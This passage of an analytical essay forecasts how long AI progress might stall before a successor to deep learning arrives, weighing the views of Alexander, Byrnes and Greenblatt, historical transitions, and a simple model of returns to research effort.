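The transition gap after expert systems therefore varied by task. If we date their saturation to 1987, the gap was negative in speech recognition, about five years in written language and at most 25 years in image recognition. The last figure is probably too high, because AlexNet beat specialised programs that researchers had been improving for years. The second winter was mainly a lack of money and confidence, so its 20 years are probably too pessimistic an estimate of the next transition gap.

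### Alexander's case for a short stall

In Astral Codex Ten's essay on new paradigms, Alexander predicts that a stall would cause only "a few months of confusion". He argues that leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better. If the improvement stopped, they would try the proposals they already had until one worked, and progress would continue from where it had left off. Alexander attributes most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to scaling up, but a successor found in 2030 could use computing power that companies had already built.

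OpenAI could scale up reasoning training quickly after o1 because it already had the chips, so a successor that ran on the same chips could probably grow as quickly. A successor that learned mainly by acting in the physical world might have to wait for data, as neural networks did in the 1990s.

Proof could also come quickly if the successor's advantage was obvious. In small-scale tests by Gundlach and colleagues, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimate a 77-fold difference at the scale of 2017 training runs. A company could find a gain like that with a cheap experiment. But if a method overtakes its rivals only at a large scale, the company would have to fund increasingly expensive tests without knowing whether the method would ever win.

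Alexander's argument is weakest on whether a workable successor idea exists, since having many proposals doesn't guarantee that one will work. The late 1980s count against the argument. Backpropagation was already in print when expert systems stalled, but it didn't transform the field until 2012. Alexander could reply that researchers then lacked the computing power and data to test it properly, and that companies now have plenty of both. That is a good reply only for ideas that need the same resources as current models.

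The average wait could be long even if a short wait is likely. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a workable successor already exists and would take six months to scale up, and a 30% chance that the wait would be ten years. The median wait is then six months, but the average is more than three years.

A stall could also lead investors to withdraw the money needed to end it. Investors quickly abandoned expert systems once sales slumped. After a similar collapse, data centres would still exist and computing power might become cheaper for small research groups, but companies might stop funding large experiments with uncertain results.

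### Does investment in one method starve its rivals?

Alexander's view that companies won't pursue new paradigms while scaling works is a problem for the rest of the argument, because the less companies spend on alternatives now, the less developed those alternatives will be when they need one.

The main AI textbooks of the 1970s and 1980s covered only methods that use symbols and rules, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM. Patrick Winston's textbook never mentioned neural networks, although he specialised in machine learning and computer vision, and Elaine Rich's dismissed them in two sentences. Haigh also finds that AI research became more varied after the dominant methods lost favour.

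Neural networks survived because researchers could work on them elsewhere, particularly in engineering and psychology departments. Neglect probably delayed deep learning, but so did the shortage of data and computing power, and we can't tell how many of the 26 years each accounts for.

Today's alternatives are less neglected. LeCun's company reportedly raised $1 billion, which is only about a tenth of what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in a quarter, but AlexNet needed just two graphics chips. Leading developers also test some new designs at full scale, such as the hybrid Kimi K3. They have more reason to fund changes that fit into a language model than methods that would replace it, so most of the available candidates are probably close relatives of the transformer. A stall would last longer if ending it required a more distant successor.

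### Byrnes's different paradigm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects most of the wait to be for the idea behind a successor. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never match people at open-ended projects, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without help. He thinks this requires a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, and guesses that it is 5 to 25 years away.

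Byrnes infers, mainly from the human brain, that a fairly simple general learning method exists and that nobody has found it. People use much the same brain design to farm, write software and go to the moon, and the plan for that design must be simple enough to fit in the genome. The brain shows that such a method is possible, but not how hard it is to discover or whether language models could reach the same abilities by another route.

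Once researchers make the new method work at all, Byrnes expects it to go from seeming irrelevant to surpassing people at almost everything within two years, with at most about 30 person-years of further research. Language models became useful early by imitating human writing. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go from scratch. By the time it could do valuable intellectual work, most of the obstacles to further progress would be gone.

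Byrnes also expects the new method to need less than a thousandth of the computing power used to train the language models of 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²². That is about a thirtieth of the computation in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training, which cost roughly $1 million. If Byrnes is right, many small groups could afford the training, and scaling up would add almost no wait.

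Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes that people would build worse versions first. An early brain-like system might need 1,000 times the computation a human brain does in a lifetime to match top experts. Developers could run it on a large cluster, train it partly by imitation or combine it with a language model. Greenblatt therefore expects these early systems to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman one on a single gaming chip.

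Greenblatt also disputes the comparison with Go. Programs took many years to go from weak human play to the top level, and people used human games and rules of thumb to build good programs along the way. Greenblatt estimates that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play.

Part of the disagreement is about how much a new method can still be improved. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or by about 30% a year. Byrnes takes this as modest support for the view that researchers quickly get close to a new method's limits.

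He mentions image recognition as a possible counterexample but had not checked it, and it does turn out to be one. The computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, an efficiency gain of about 72% a year, so the method had plenty of room for improvement after it took the lead. With one case on each side, Greenblatt's slower transition seems more likely, because developers usually use an imperfect version if it is valuable.

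### What could happen to r?

A successor could change how much progress researchers get for their effort and how long they wait for it. Suppose a field has put 1,000 researcher-years into the old method, with a returns parameter, r, of 1.2, and then puts another 1,000 into the successor.

If r stays at 1.2 and the new method builds directly on the old one, a doubling of effort raises efficiency 2.3-fold, as it would have without the new method. If r jumps to 2, efficiency rises fourfold. A new method could also bring a one-off gain. If it is eight times as efficient from the start and r stays at 1.2, the total gain is 18-fold. Someone who measured r over the whole period would get 4.2 and might wrongly expect the next doubling of effort to produce a similar gain.

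The new method might instead start behind. Suppose it has one-eighth of the old method's efficiency, and people have spent only ten researcher-years on it. If earlier work on the old method doesn't help, then:

efficiency relative to the old method = 1/8 × (total effort on the new method / 10)^r

With an r of 1.2, the new method catches up after another 47 researcher-years. By the end of the 1,000 researcher-years, it is 32 times as efficient as the old method. Progress is fast because doubling a small amount of past effort takes few researcher-years. With an r of 0.4, however, the new method hasn't caught up by then.

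| Transition | Efficiency after 1,000 more researcher-years (old method today = 1) |
|---|---|
| r stays at 1.2 | 2.3 |
| r jumps to 2 | 4 |
| One-off eightfold gain, then an r of 1.2 | 18 |
| Starts at one-eighth, with an r of 1.2 | 32 |
| Starts at one-eighth, with an r of 0.4 | 0.8 |

The change from LSTMs to transformers looks most like the one-off gain, except that its benefit kept growing with computing power. Chan and colleagues also warn that existing estimates of r may count gains that depended on larger computers as software gains. Forethought treats gains that depend on scale as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to the future. If a successor arrived after computing power had stopped growing, its measured r could be much lower than the transformer's, even if the idea was just as good.

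Reasoning models are the best evidence for a faster pace after a transition. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. But a faster pace doesn't mean that r rose, because companies were also putting in more effort.

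Neural translation started well behind phrase-based systems and caught up within about two years, but neural networks for images took decades to catch up. In other industries, most technologies that started out behind the leader never passed it.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect rapid early gains. Tadepalli points out that researchers can find each idea only once, and that they have already used up some easy gains in AI, such as removing duplicated text from training data. A new method would probably offer new easy gains while also benefiting from the cleaner data. This makes a temporary rise in r more plausible than a permanent one.

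### How much could AI researchers shorten the waits?

If returns stalled, companies would still have their existing AI systems, which could help look for a successor. These systems would probably shorten the wait for the idea more than they would shorten the rest of the wait.

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as an example of how an idea can stay undiscovered despite a $1 million prize. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof has 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

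The proof weakens the case for Byrnes's 2025 expectation that language models would only ever be research tools. But mathematicians knew exactly what they wanted to prove and could check by computer whether they had succeeded. Nobody can state precisely what a successor to deep learning should look like, and the only reliable way to judge a candidate is to train it. Models' failure to design useful AI tests for METR also suggests they are still poor at deciding which experiments are worth running.

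The wait for proof would shrink less, because experiments need computing power as well as researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the effect depends on how easily one can replace the other, measured by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research however many AI researchers there are. At 0.5, with researchers and chips equally important at the start, 100 times as many researchers would not quite double the effective research effort. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers could keep speeding up the work by designing smaller or better experiments.

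The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle which case applies. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, but the company's computing power was growing too. AI researchers would have less computing power to work with if a stall also stopped investment in chips.

AI would do the least to shorten the wait for scaling up. It can write the software that a new design needs, which would have helped the developers of hybrid models, but it can't do much to speed up the construction of chip factories and power plants. A large training run also takes months, however quickly researchers prepare it. This wait would be long only if the successor needed hardware or data that companies didn't already have.
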